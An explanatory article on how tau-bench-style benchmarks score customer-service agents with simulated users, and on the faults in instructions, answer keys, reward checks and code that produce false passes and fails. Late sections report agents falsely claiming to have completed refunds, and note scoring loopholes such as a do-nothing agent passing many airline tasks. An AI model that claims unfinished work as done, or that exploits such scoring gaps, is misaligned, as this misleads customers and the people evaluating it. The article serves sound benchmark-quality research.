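# Reliability of reward functions and user simulators in benchmarks for tool-using language agents

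## How a benchmark with a simulated user produces a score

A language agent is a language model that can call software tools as well as write text. Companies use such agents in customer service, where they talk with customers, look up orders and change records while following company rules. Researchers compare agents at this work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a program that scores each attempt. A customer-service task needs a customer, but hiring people for thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive. Several benchmarks therefore use a second language model, called the user simulator, to play the customer from a written script.

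The best-known benchmark of this type is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Sierra released it in June 2024, τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) set out the basic design, which judges an agent mainly by the state in which it leaves the database. Other developers still build on that idea. In October, Kundu (2026) presented Microsoft's ThinkingBox in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*. ThinkingBox also grades the records an agent leaves behind, and it runs each task twenty times.

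A score from such a benchmark depends on more than the agent. People write the customer's script and annotate the right answer, a language model that sometimes makes mistakes plays the customer, and ordinary code runs the simulated shop. An error in any of these can affect the agent's score, and readers can't detect it from the score alone.

### Why a language model plays the customer

Earlier tests of dialogue systems mostly used recorded conversations. The system under test supplied the next line, and the test compared that line with the recording. The recorded customer cannot react to what the system says, so if the system asks for an order number where the original clerk asked for an email address, the customer's next line still answers the question about the email address.

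Simulated customers built from hand-written rules or symbolic specifications can react, but only in ways their designers foresaw, and every new domain needs new rules. Some teams paid crowdworkers to hold the conversations, which gives real human behaviour, but every repeat costs more money. Yao and colleagues point out that most tool-use benchmarks of the period avoided the problem by giving the agent all the information it needed in a single opening message.

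A language model needs only a paragraph of plain English to play a customer in a new situation. Because it samples its words, it phrases the same request differently each time, so a researcher can run one task many times and see whether the agent copes with the variation. But the simulator makes mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retail simulator inherited from τ-bench had a 12 percent rate of critical errors, which prevent the agent from completing the task.

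### The parts, and what each can see

The original τ-bench has two domains, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can look at the database directly. The agent reaches it through tools, which are short Python functions. In retail, seven of them write to the database, for example to cancel an order or return an item, and eight do not. The tools are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same result.

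The agent also receives the domain policy, the written rules of the business, as standing instructions before the conversation starts. The tools enforce some of these rules. A call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Other rules depend on the agent alone, such as the airline's free baggage allowance, which varies with membership status and cabin class. The booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so an agent that misreads the allowance will write a wrong number into the reservation. A later check of the database can find that error, but a violation that leaves no record in the database is much harder to catch.

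The user simulator, a version of GPT-4 in the original experiments, follows a hidden user instruction that gives the customer an identity, a goal, some preferences and perhaps a mood. It also receives the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls or their results, so it cannot check whether the agent actually issued a refund it reports.

The agent never sees the user instruction, so it has to ask the customer what they want. It also has no access to the answer key, the annotation that lists the correct database changes and any facts the agent must tell the customer. Only the reward function, the program that scores a finished episode (one complete run of one task), has access to the answer key. The score depends on the final database and the agent's messages to the customer, not on the other steps the agent took.

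Yao and colleagues formally describe the benchmark as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting in a world that the agent can observe only in part. The state consists of the database and the user. Each agent action is either a tool call, which changes the database in a fixed way, or a message, to which the simulator returns a randomly sampled reply. Runs of the same task can therefore differ only because the agent's words and the simulated user's replies are sampled at random.

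τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too. The customer holds an imaginary phone with its own small database, and only the customer can switch off its airplane mode. An agent that has worked out the fault still has to talk the customer through the repair. Barres and colleagues call this dual control. It changes what the simulator can observe, since a customer with a phone can check whether the data connection works and need not take the agent's word for it. The retail and airline customers still have no tools.

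### One task from start to score

In a retail task that Yao and colleagues print in full, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who lives at postal code 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available, and she must bring up the return and the exchange together. If the shop can do only one, her instructions read, "you prefer to do whatever saves you most money", but she also wants to know how much each option would save. The last line sets her manner: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

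The answer key for this task has two parts. The first is a single database action, a call to `return_delivered_order_items` with Mei's order (#W2890441), the item number of the water bottle (2366567022) and her credit card (`credit_card_1061405`). The second is a pair of numbers, "54.04" and "41.64", that must appear in the agent's messages.

A successful episode goes roughly as follows. Mei opens with a terse request covering all three items. The agent finds her account and reads the order. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot have both. The agent works out how much each option would save. Returning the bottle saves its full price of $54.04. Exchanging the bed and chair saves $41.64, which takes more lookups to calculate because the agent must find the cheapest version of each and subtract its price from what Mei paid. The agent reports both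 figures. Mei, following her instruction, chooses the return, which saves $12.40 more. The agent asks her to confirm and calls the return tool, which changes the order's status to "return requested". When Mei has nothing more to ask, the simulator sends a stop marker and the episode ends.

The reward function then computes

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the annotated action produces. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text, here the two numbers. Because the function multiplies the factors, there is no partial credit. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 gets 0, and so does one that quotes both savings perfectly and then exchanges the chair.

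The rule otherwise leaves the agent free to look up the order once or ten times, ask its questions in any sequence, and be friendly or curt. But the comparison covers the whole database, so if the agent returns the bottle correctly and also changes Mei's address, r_action is 0.

This scoring method works only if the task has one correct outcome, and much of Mei's script exists to guarantee that. Without the line about saving the most money, the simulator might choose the return in one run and the exchange in another, and the answer key could match only one of them. Yao and colleagues gave the payment method as another example. If the instruction does not name one, the simulated customer may answer differently in different runs, and the final database will differ too. To prevent this, they wrote each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, fixed the wording and repeated these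 steps until they were satisfied that no ambiguity remained.

### Running a task more than once

One successful episode shows that an agent can solve a task, but a business that handles thousands of similar requests also needs to know how often it will. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several solutions, test them and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit customer service, where a failed run may already have cancelled a customer's booking by mistake.

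To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate is

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a task has fewer than k successes, it contributes zero.

For example, an agent might attempt each of two tasks four times, solving the first every time and the second twice. With k = 1, the task scores are 4/4 and 2/4, so pass^1 is 0.75, the ordinary average success rate. With k = 2, each task has C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs of runs. Both runs succeed in all six pairs for the first task, but in only one pair for the second, because only two of its runs succeeded. So pass^2 is (1 + 1/6) / 2, or about 0.58, while pass@2 for the same runs is about 0.92.

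Suppose a second agent solves each of the two tasks three times out of four. Its pass^1 is also 0.75, but its pass^2 is only 0.50, because C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) is 3/6 for both tasks. The two agents have the same average success rate, even though the first can be trusted with one task and often fails the other, while the second is somewhat unreliable at both.

### The scores since 2024

In the original experiments GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, solved only about 61 percent of the retail tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was about 25 percent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 91.9 percent on the retail tasks of τ²-bench and 99.3 percent on telecom, and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 82.0 and 98.7 percent. The early and recent scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the rise is not an exact measure of progress,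 but it is too large to be explained by the change of version alone.

Top scores are lower on newer, harder tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and the best model at release solved about 25 percent of the tasks. According to Barres, a co-author of τ²-bench, the best score had reached 37.4 percent by May 2026.

A benchmark's own faults matter more when scores are high. When the best agent failed four retail tasks in ten, a few badly written tasks had little effect on the overall result. Anthropic's telecom score of 99.3 percent is an average over five trials. On the standard set of 114 telecom tasks, that means about four failures in 570 episodes. A single ambiguous task or a handful of simulator errors could account for all of them. The airline tasks have many known faults. Anthropic left that domain out of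 its results because the benchmark had not yet incorporated fixes for policy loopholes that the company had reported earlier. On its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, Princeton HAL, a university project that tests agents, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in their grading or specification.

### Where the score can go wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy score. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the score is positive if and only if the agent solved the task. A benchmark needs both for its scores to measure ability.

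When outcome validity fails, an episode that did not solve the task scores 1 (a false pass), or an episode that did solve it scores 0 (a false fail). Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that r = 1 might be necessary for success but not sufficient. For example, their policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it makes a return, but a return made without confirmation leaves the database in the same state.

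A task is invalid if a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested, or if even a fully able agent cannot succeed. In either case, the score may accurately record the episode but mislead about the agent. For example, if the simulated Mei ends the conversation before the agent can return the water bottle, 0 is the correct score for that episode, but it is not evidence that the agent would have failed a customer who stayed.

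The errors enter through the task specification (the user instruction, the policy and the answer key), the scoring rule, the user simulator, and the environment or code that runs the test. An error in any of these can count against the agent or in its favour. The cases in the table are invented, and all use the Mei Davis task.

| Source of error | The agent gets the blame | The agent gets the credit |
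|---|---|---|
| Task specification | The instruction omits Mei's wish for the larger saving. She picks the exchange, the agent carries it out, and the database does not match the answer key. | The instruction has Mei announce that an order allows only one change, so an agent that never read the policy avoids the trap. |
| Scoring rule | The agent gives the saving as "54 dollars and 4 cents". Mei would understand, but the text check finds no "54.04". | The agent makes the return without asking Mei to confirm. The database looks the same as if it had asked. |
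| User simulator | Mei ends the conversation before she has confirmed the return. | Mei goes beyond her script and corrects the agent's arithmetic. |
| Environment or code | The return tool gives an error on a correct call. | A return from an earlier run is still in the database, which matches the answer key before the agent has done anything. |

Errors in the agent's favour attract less attention, since developers have more reason to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. Zhu and colleagues found a large one in the airline domain. In some tasks, a customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty messages also left the database unchanged, and it passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the agent based on GPT-4o.

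Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity, because the silent agent succeeds with no knowledge of airline rules. If the task is to leave the booking unchanged, the agent did solve it, but the task is a poor test, and the designer should change it so that success requires some action. One could equally call this a failure of outcome validity. If the task is to recognise a forbidden request and tell the customer it is forbidden, the agent did not solve it and the score is wrong. The reward function should then also check that the customer received a refusal.

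The choice of scoring rule can determine whether an episode counts as a success. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored the same τ²-bench episodes in four ways, and a language model judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 percent of them. Faults in the code can also be hard to detect from the scores. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard had listed normal-looking scores for one agent setup, but dropped them after its maintainers found test-set examples in the file of demonstrations that the setup gave to the model.

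Sorting failures by cause takes extra work. The code repository for Sierra's *tau-bench* includes a tool that attributes each failed episode to the user, the agent or the environment. None of these categories clearly covers a scoring rule that rejects a good answer. The tool also examines only failed episodes, so it cannot find episodes that passed but should have failed.

Repeated runs do not remove these errors either, and the effect on pass^k depends on the type of error. If an agent is perfect but one answer key in ten is wrong, it fails the same tasks every time, so its pass^k is 0.90 whether k is 1 or 8. If instead all the answer keys are right but the simulator ruins a random 5 percent of episodes, the agent's pass^1 is 0.95 but its pass^8 is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 0.66, which makes a perfect agent look erratic. The do-nothing agent behaves identically in every run, so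 it looks fully consistent by this measure, and its pass^8 on the airline tasks should also be about 38 percent.

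## Writing user instructions that allow one correct outcome

A customer of the simulated shop wants to cancel a pending order. The retail policy accepts two reasons, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake", and the database stores whichever one the agent enters. If the user instruction gives no reason, the simulator has to make one up when the agent asks, and it may choose a different one in the next run. The answer key contains only one reason, so an agent that correctly records the customer's answer still fails whenever the simulator picks the other. If the simulator picks each reason half the time, an agent that makes no mistakes has a pass^1 of 0.5 on this task and a pass^4 of about 0.06.

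*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) manually reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found two retail tasks whose answer keys accepted only one of the two permitted reasons for cancelling an order. A real shop would hardly care which reason it has on file, but the reward function compares every database field. The instruction writer therefore has to anticipate every question whose answer ends up in the database and specify those answers in the instruction.

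The writer can resolve an ambiguity by putting a reason in the customer's script, adding a rule to the policy, or listing every acceptable result in the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues chose the answer key for the two cancellations. This lets the conversation vary, but it works only if the list is complete.

### How an instruction goes wrong

Some instructions are ambiguous because the writer did not check the customer's records. For example, "Pay with the credit card" is ambiguous when the customer's profile lists two cards and only one matches the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues counted 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions that lacked necessary detail. Other instructions conflict with the answer key because of a simple mistake. In one airline task, the travellers in the instruction were Raj and Liam, but the seats in the answer key were booked for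 Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson, so an agent that booked the right people would always fail.

A missing preference is harder to spot because there is no odd phrase to notice. In another airline task, a customer books a ticket that allows three free bags, but the answer key expected none. An agent that added the free bags broke no rule that Cuadron and colleagues could find, so they made both zero and three bags acceptable. τ²-bench instead resolves the ambiguity in its airline policy, which forbids adding bags that the customer does not need.

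The instructions must also give the simulated customer the facts a real customer would know. Retail agents must identify every customer by email address, or by name and postal code. Barres and colleagues print the instructions for one customer, Ivan Hernandez, who wants to cancel an air purifier and does not remember his email address. His instructions include his postal code, 92133. Without it, no agent could identify him within the rules, so even a perfect agent would fail any version of the task that required a change to his order. The τ²-bench simulator is instructed not to invent missing facts. If it can't continue without one, it ends the conversation with a special marker that a reviewer can at least search for in the logs.

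Other tasks contradict the policy. In one airline task, the customer complains about a delay but does not want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key included one for $150. In a retail task on Mei Davis's order, #W2890441, the agent had to exchange an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. Princeton HAL also found airline tasks with dates in the past, which made the requested actions impossible.

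People can disagree about what the policy requires. In one airline task, the customer says that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original answer key, the agent leaves the booking alone, but Cuadron and colleagues changed the key so that the agent cancels. Their correction looks doubtful because the τ²-bench policy lists four grounds for cancelling (a booking less than 24 hours old, a cancellation by the airline, a business ticket, or insurance that covers the reason), and an earlier phone call is not among them. The agent should probably refuse unless the booking qualifies on one of those grounds.

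An instruction can also contain too much information. Barres and colleagues give another instruction in which a customer wants to repeat a flight she took on May 10 but does not know its number. If the instruction included the number, the simulator might volunteer it, and the agent would not have to search her past bookings. The episode would still score 1, so nobody would have a reason to check it.

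Finally, a task may simply have several right answers. One customer asks for the second-cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco, and two different pairs of flights fit that description. The original answer key accepted one pair. (Many of the other alternatives that Cuadron and colleagues added only put the same actions in a different order, such as cancelling one order before or after changing another. Those should make no difference to a score that depends on the final database, since both orders leave the same records.)

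The policy can also create extra solutions. The τ²-bench airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but allows a cabin change on any ticket with no flown segments. An agent can therefore upgrade the customer to economy and then change the flight. An annotator who considers only the first rule may record refusal as the correct outcome, and the agent then gets 0 for helping the customer within the rules.

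### Testing the wording with an agent

Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps in τ-bench by repeatedly running tests and rewording the instructions. Reading transcripts works especially well for finding missing preferences. If the writer of an instruction never thought about payment, the agent will still ask about it, and the transcript will show the simulator making up an answer.

As a statistical check, they then looked at more than 40 runs and reinspected the tasks that the agent never or rarely solved. A task the agent fails 40 times in a row may just be very hard, so a person still has to read it and decide. But the check lets that person focus on the tasks most likely to have a broken answer key.

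This check is crude, though. A task with no successes in 40 runs probably has a true success rate below about 7 percent, as it would if the answer key were simply wrong. The missing cancellation reason would lower a perfect agent's success rate only to about 50 percent, which would have looked ordinary because agents of the time failed so many retail tasks. A script that gives the solution away raises the success rate, so the task is among the least likely to be inspected.

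The agent in these runs was gpt-4-turbo, and tuning all the instructions with one model introduces a bias. The transcripts show only the questions this agent asks and the solutions it finds. If gpt-4-turbo never tries upgrading a basic economy ticket before changing the flight, the annotator never learns that the answer key should allow for it. A later, stronger agent may find that route and lose points for it. Tuning this way is also likely to fix faults that hurt gpt-4-turbo but leave those that hurt only other models.

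The simulator can also hide an ambiguous instruction. If the model playing the customer always answers "no longer needed" when its script gives no reason, forty runs will show no variation, and the task will look sound until someone switches to a simulator that answers differently. It is hard to say how large these effects are in τ-bench without repeating the annotation with another model. The obvious remedy is to test each draft with agents and simulators from several developers, which requires more runs but no new method.

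### Structured fields and a review loop

τ-bench instructions are single paragraphs, in which identity, wishes, conditions and mood run together. Barres and colleagues split them into four fields for τ²-bench. The reason for the call holds what the customer wants. Known information holds facts such as a name or user ID. Unknown information lists what the customer cannot tell the agent, and the task instructions cover how to behave and what to do if the agent offers or refuses something. Each task also has a note, for the benchmark's maintainers, on which ability it is meant to test.

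The field for unknown information is the most useful addition. When the instructions are a single paragraph, a missing email address could mean that Ivan doesn't know it or that the author forgot to include it. A separate field makes the author decide whether Ivan knows it.

Ivan's task instructions show how much a script may have to cover, because they specify what he does after each refusal. He first asks when his order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he asks to cancel the air purifier. If the agent can't cancel one item, he asks to cancel the whole order, but if the refund can't go to a gift card, he cancels nothing. The retail policy sends refunds to the original payment method, so unless Ivan paid by gift card, the only correct outcome is an unchanged order, which an agent that does nothing would also produce.

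The review loop starts with a simulated conversation, as in τ-bench, but reviewers can correct passing mistakes by the agent or the simulator that would otherwise end the conversation early. In a long script like Ivan's, an early mistake left uncorrected would keep reviewers from seeing the rest. The reviewers then rewrite instructions that specify too little or too much, and tasks that have more than one solution.

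The loop missed some faults. In their audit, Cuadron and colleagues report that the airline and retail faults they found in τ-bench were still present in τ²-bench. Sierra merged many of the fixes from that audit into τ³-bench, along with others from outside contributors. *J-tau* (October 2026), which presents a Japanese version of the benchmark, describes τ-bench as still having some unsolvable tasks and some with more than one right answer, despite revisions.

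### Sophia Silva's flight

Sophia Silva, the customer who has forgotten her flight number, wants to book the same flight from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26, one way, and will accept no other. She wants to bring Kevin Smith, whose date of birth is in her script. She has no bags, needs no insurance and is "ok with economy". She will pay up to $500, and she books for herself alone "if and only if the price is above $500". She will pay only with one of her travel certificates.

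Much of the booking is fixed. The script gives the date, trip type, bags, insurance and Kevin's details, and the agent can find the flight in the user's booking history and her date of birth in her profile. The number of passengers and the payment depend on the fare and the value of her certificates, so whether the instruction allows only one final state depends on numbers in the database. The fares and certificates in this table are invented to test each branch.

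| Economy fare per person | Certificates | What the instruction leads to | One final state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $250 and $400 | Both travel. The $400 certificate covers the $360. | Yes |
| $180 | $400 and $500 | Both travel, and either certificate covers the price. | No. The booking records which certificate paid, and Sophia has no preference. |
| $180 | $150 and $250 | The price is below $500, so she may not drop Kevin, and no certificate covers it. | Yes, no booking, but only if the simulator takes "if and only if" literally. |
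| $300 | $250 and $400 | Two tickets cost $600, so Sophia travels alone on the $400 certificate. | Yes |
| $520 | $400 and $600 | She should drop Kevin, but her own ticket still costs more than $500. | No. One sentence has her book, and another sets a limit that rules it out. |

The database holds only one fare for that flight and date, so a correct agent reaches only one of these rows. An annotator can look up the fare and the certificates, confirm that this row has a single outcome, and ignore the other rows. But the annotator has to repeat the check whenever the database changes, and a reader who has only the instruction cannot do it.

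Sophia's request for an aisle and a middle seat together causes a problem in any row, because this airline's reservations have no field for seats. An honest agent has to tell her that it cannot assign them. The script doesn't specify whether the seats are a condition of booking, so Sophia might book anyway or she might insist, in which case the policy arguably requires a transfer to a human agent. If she drops Kevin, the seat request no longer makes sense.

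Her cabin preference is also ambiguous. The airline sells basic economy as a separate class. If two economy tickets cost more than $500 and two basic economy tickets cost less, a helpful agent might point this out, and "ok with economy" does not make clear whether the simulator should accept. Accepting leaves two passengers in basic economy, while refusing leaves one in economy. Two more sentences in the script would fix both problems, one saying that she would like the seats but will give them up, and the other that she will fly only in economy.

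### Generating tasks from code

Barres and colleagues avoided much of this manual work in the telecom domain by building tasks out of small faults in the customer's phone or account. Each fault has three sets of functions. Initialization functions create the problem, for example by switching airplane mode on. Solution functions repair it, and must be tools that the agent or the customer has. Assertion functions test whether the repair worked, for example by checking that the phone's service status is "connected".

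A program groups faults that exclude each other or are alternatives to each other, then takes at most one fault from each group and joins their functions into one task. Three groups of two faults each would give 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 tasks, because each group can contribute either fault or neither, and the case with no faults does not count. The telecom domain has 15 groups, covering loss of service, mobile data and picture messaging, which yield 2,285 tasks. The standard benchmark uses 114 of these tasks, chosen to balance the types of problem and the number of faults, with between two and nine faults in each.

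The program also checks each task without any language model. Let s₀ be the state after initialization, sⱼ the state after the first j of n solution steps, and A(s) equal to 1 if every assertion holds in state s and 0 otherwise. If the program tests after every step, the task passes when

A(sₙ) = 1, and A(sⱼ) = 0 for every j < n.

In one example, a customer named John Smith has no service because airplane mode is on and his SIM card is loose. A starts at 0 and stays at 0 after he turns airplane mode off, because the status bar still shows no signal. After he reseats the card, the phone connects and A becomes 1.

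This proves that the goal state can be reached with the available tools, which is not true of some airline tasks. It also proves that the task does not start in that state, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass. It does not quite prove that every step is needed. A useless first step followed by a sufficient second one would pass this check, although this is unlikely when each step repairs a fault that the program has just created. It also does not prove that there is only one solution, but that does little harm here because the assertions accept any sequence of actions that ends with a working phone.

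The check does not cover the wording of the user's instructions. In another telecom task, John's mobile data is slow, and the policy lets customers who have used up their allowance either buy more data or change plans. John's script says that he will pay for 2 GB of extra data if necessary but will not change his plan. If someone deleted that sentence, the solution functions would still run and the assertions would still hold, because the program adds the data directly without asking John. In a real episode, the simulated John might refuse to pay or choose a bigger plan.

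The check does not test solutions against the policy either. Barres and colleagues had language models write the telecom policy from the tasks and their solutions, then revised the tools, policy and faults together by hand. Ensuring that the policy permits a workable solution therefore depends on careful human review.

Some evidence suggests that wording affects telecom scores even when it changes neither the starting state nor the assertions. Each task received at random either no personality for the customer, an easy one (a patient 41-year-old office administrator) or a hard one (a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and volunteers nothing). Agents tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. With no personality described, they did about as badly as with the hard customer, or worse. Random assignment divides the 114 tasks into groups of around 38, so part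 of the difference could come from harder tasks landing in one group.

The method also suits some domains better than others. Code can simulate a fault such as a loose SIM card and check that it has been fixed. But Sophia's budget and her preference about middle seats exist only in her script, and no function can test whether the script states them clearly.

### Vague and changing requests

Real customers don't arrive with a rule for every price, so a benchmark whose customers have decided everything in advance may miss much of what makes the job hard. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on software operations, describes τ-bench as testing whether an agent follows a stated rule under a clear instruction. The paper's own tasks keep the rule fixed but make the instruction vague, so the agent must decide whether to act, what to act on, and how far to go.

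The objection is partly mistaken, because the agent never sees the user instruction. Sophia can open with "I need a flight to Philadelphia", and under the τ²-bench guidelines, the simulator holds back details until the agent asks. The agent then faces a vague request even though the instruction is complete. A complete instruction does exclude a customer who is undecided and whose choice depends on how the agent presents the options. It can in principle include changes of mind and impossible requests, but someone has to write them in.

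Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Task*, did this on a large scale with the retail domain of τ²-bench. They reversed the usual order by having a language model first explore the shop's tools and carry out a series of actions, then having a second model write a customer request that those actions would satisfy. Because the actions had already run, an agent could certainly reach each task's final database. They kept 912 of 1,000 explorations, and after further filtering by another language model they had 1,099 tasks of three types.

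In 473 ambiguous tasks, the simulator reveals an essential detail, such as an order number, only when the agent asks for it. In 279 changing tasks, the customer switches goals or adds a request partway through. These changes are scripted, so the final state is still known in advance. The other 347 tasks are infeasible. Checking the final state is not enough for these, because a refusal usually leaves it unchanged, so each task instead lists actions the agent must and must not take. For example, if a customer wants to cancel an order that has already arrived, the agent must look up its status and must not call the cancellation tool.

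Withholding information affected a large model less than one might expect. To isolate the effect, Wang and colleagues reran the ambiguous tasks with a customer who was free to volunteer the details. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, had a pass^1 of 0.775 with this customer and 0.767 with the one who withheld them. Its pass^3 fell further, from 0.727 to 0.674. The pass^1 of the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 0.690 to 0.560. Changing and infeasible tasks were harder for the large model, at 0.602 and 0.557, though this comparison is looser because the tasks are different.

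So a benchmark can tightly control the hidden script and still simulate a vague customer, and for capable models the vagueness that τ-bench already allows may not be the main difficulty. However, these tasks have the same weakness as the telecom generator. Running the actions first proves that the final state can be reached, but not that the written request allows only that state. To check the request, Wang and colleagues relied on a language model's scores for realism, necessity and correctness, and had people check a sample.

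Two other benchmarks keep vague tasks gradable without using a simulated customer scripted to be vague. *AM-Bench* (2026) starts from 48 fully specified computer tasks with checkable outcomes, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. It makes six versions of each by removing information from the request, the guidance, the tool descriptions or the tools' replies. Because every vague version has a complete original, testers can see how much of an agent's failure comes from the missing information. *AM-Bench* also compares each version with its original to identify what the agent could still find out, and records every change in notes that the agent can't read.

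*Coding Agents Are Guessing* rewards agents more for staying within scope than for finishing the task. In its tasks, an agent that guesses wrong may delete the wrong branch or restart the wrong service, and the scoring compares the agent's decision to ask or act with the true state of the system. This scoring suits requests with many acceptable results, because the task writer only has to know what the agent must leave alone.

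None of these designs covers a customer who has no preference. Suppose Sophia owns two certificates, either of which would pay for the trip, and doesn't care which she uses. A script that makes her choose one gives the benchmark a single outcome but makes her less like a real customer. The answer key could instead accept both certificates, which is easy in this case but much harder for a customer who would be happy with any flight that week.

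## Scoring by final database state and required text

The original τ-bench reward function allows only one correct database, so accepting either of Sophia's certificates would require changing the function as well as the answer key. The function compares databases, which researchers call state matching, and searches the agent's messages for required text, which they call substring matching. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, also uses both, and OSWorld, which tests them on desktop computers, uses state matching.

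### How the two checks run

Scoring starts only when an episode formally ends. In τ-bench, an episode ends when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends the stop marker. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited Princeton HAL's airline leaderboard and found that a general-purpose agent often finished without triggering either event. The reward function ran on only 51 percent of that agent's episodes, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

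When the function does run, it compares the databases in three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the whole database as the agent left it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one field produces a different fingerprint.
2. It reloads the original database and carries out the annotated actions on it, with the same tools the agent had.
3. It hashes the result. If the two hashes are equal, r_action is 1.

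Replaying the actions saves the annotator a lot of work. For Mei Davis's task, the annotator writes one call to the return tool, and the tool fills in the order's new status, the returned item and the card for the refund.

However, a fault in a tool affects both databases equally, so it can hide an agent's mistake. In the original banking code, for instance, the tool that files a report of a wrong interest payment silently saves nothing, because the database has no table for such reports. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, adds the table. Its documentation describes scoring as unaffected, since the same code builds the expected and the actual database. That is true for an agent that files the report, but under the original code an agent that forgot to file it would also have matched the expected database on this point.

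The text check is much looser. Sierra's τ-bench code converts the required text and the message to lower case, deletes all commas from the message, and accepts the required text anywhere inside it. Deleting commas lets "$1,254.04" match the required text "1254.04". The same message also matches "54.04", because those characters appear at the end of the number. The code doesn't round numbers, convert words to digits, or check what a number refers to. An agent that writes 54.04 in the continental European style, "54,04", fails because deleting the comma leaves "5404".

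### Four attempts at Mei's return

The transcripts in this table are invented. In each one, the agent identifies Mei correctly and returns the water bottle for a refund to her credit card. The answer key requires this return and the numbers "54.04" and "41.64".

| What happens | r_action | r_output | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The agent quotes savings of $54.04 and $41.64. Mei chooses the return and confirms it, and the agent makes it. | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct pass |
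| B. As in A, but the agent quotes "about $54" and "about $42". | 1 | 0 | 0 | False fail |
| C. The agent makes the return without asking. It then tells Mei that this saved her $54.04 and that the exchange would have saved $41.64. | 1 | 1 | 1 | False pass |
| D. As in A, but the agent also changes the address in Mei's profile, which she never mentioned. | 0 | 1 | 0 | Correct fail |

A shop may want its staff to quote exact amounts, and if the domain policy asked for amounts to the cent, the 0 for transcript B would be fair. Zhu and colleagues likewise count it as a true failure when an agent ignores a format it was told to use. Without such a rule, the rounded figures are enough for Mei to make her choice, and she makes the same one.

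In transcript C, the agent guesses what Mei wants and happens to be right. If she had preferred the exchange, the return would have permanently ruled it out. To distinguish C from A, the reward function would have to check that the agent proposed the return and Mei agreed before the agent called the tool. On the website for their checklist, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues advise developers to measure the process in this way as well as the outcome.

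State matching works best on transcript D, where the annotator didn't have to predict the change of address. But the hash covers only the final records, so if the agent had changed the address and then changed it back, the hashes would match and the episode would score 1. Transcript D's score of 0 is also correct only if the simulator followed its script. If the simulated Mei had departed from the script and asked for a new address, the agent would have done its job, and the 0 would be a false fail.

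The database check sometimes catches an error that the text check misses. Suppose the agent swaps the figures and tells Mei that the exchange saves $54.04 and the return $41.64. Both numbers are in the message, so r_output is 1. But she is scripted to do whatever saves the most money, so she picks the exchange and r_action is 0. The database check catches the error only because her choice depends on the figures. If a customer just wants to know an amount, an agent can attach it to the wrong item and still pass.

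### Different failures with the same score

Transcripts B and D both score 0, although a shop would care far more about D. The score also doesn't show whether an agent that failed was honest about it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sorted 1,730 failed τ²-bench episodes by the agent's last message. In 616 of them, the agent said it had done something, such as issue a refund, when it had not. In 753 it did not claim success, and the remaining 361 were unclear.

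These failures have very different consequences for a business. A customer who hears that the agent can't process a refund will probably try again, while one who hears that the money is on its way may wait for weeks. The counts are approximate, because the sorting relied on lists of typical phrases. For example, a closing "shall I proceed?" counted as an honest failure, although the agent hadn't admitted to failing.

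### Passing without doing the work

The silent agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for the GPT-4o agent. In retail, it passes only 6 percent, or about 7 of 115 tasks, probably because most retail customers want something the shop can do.

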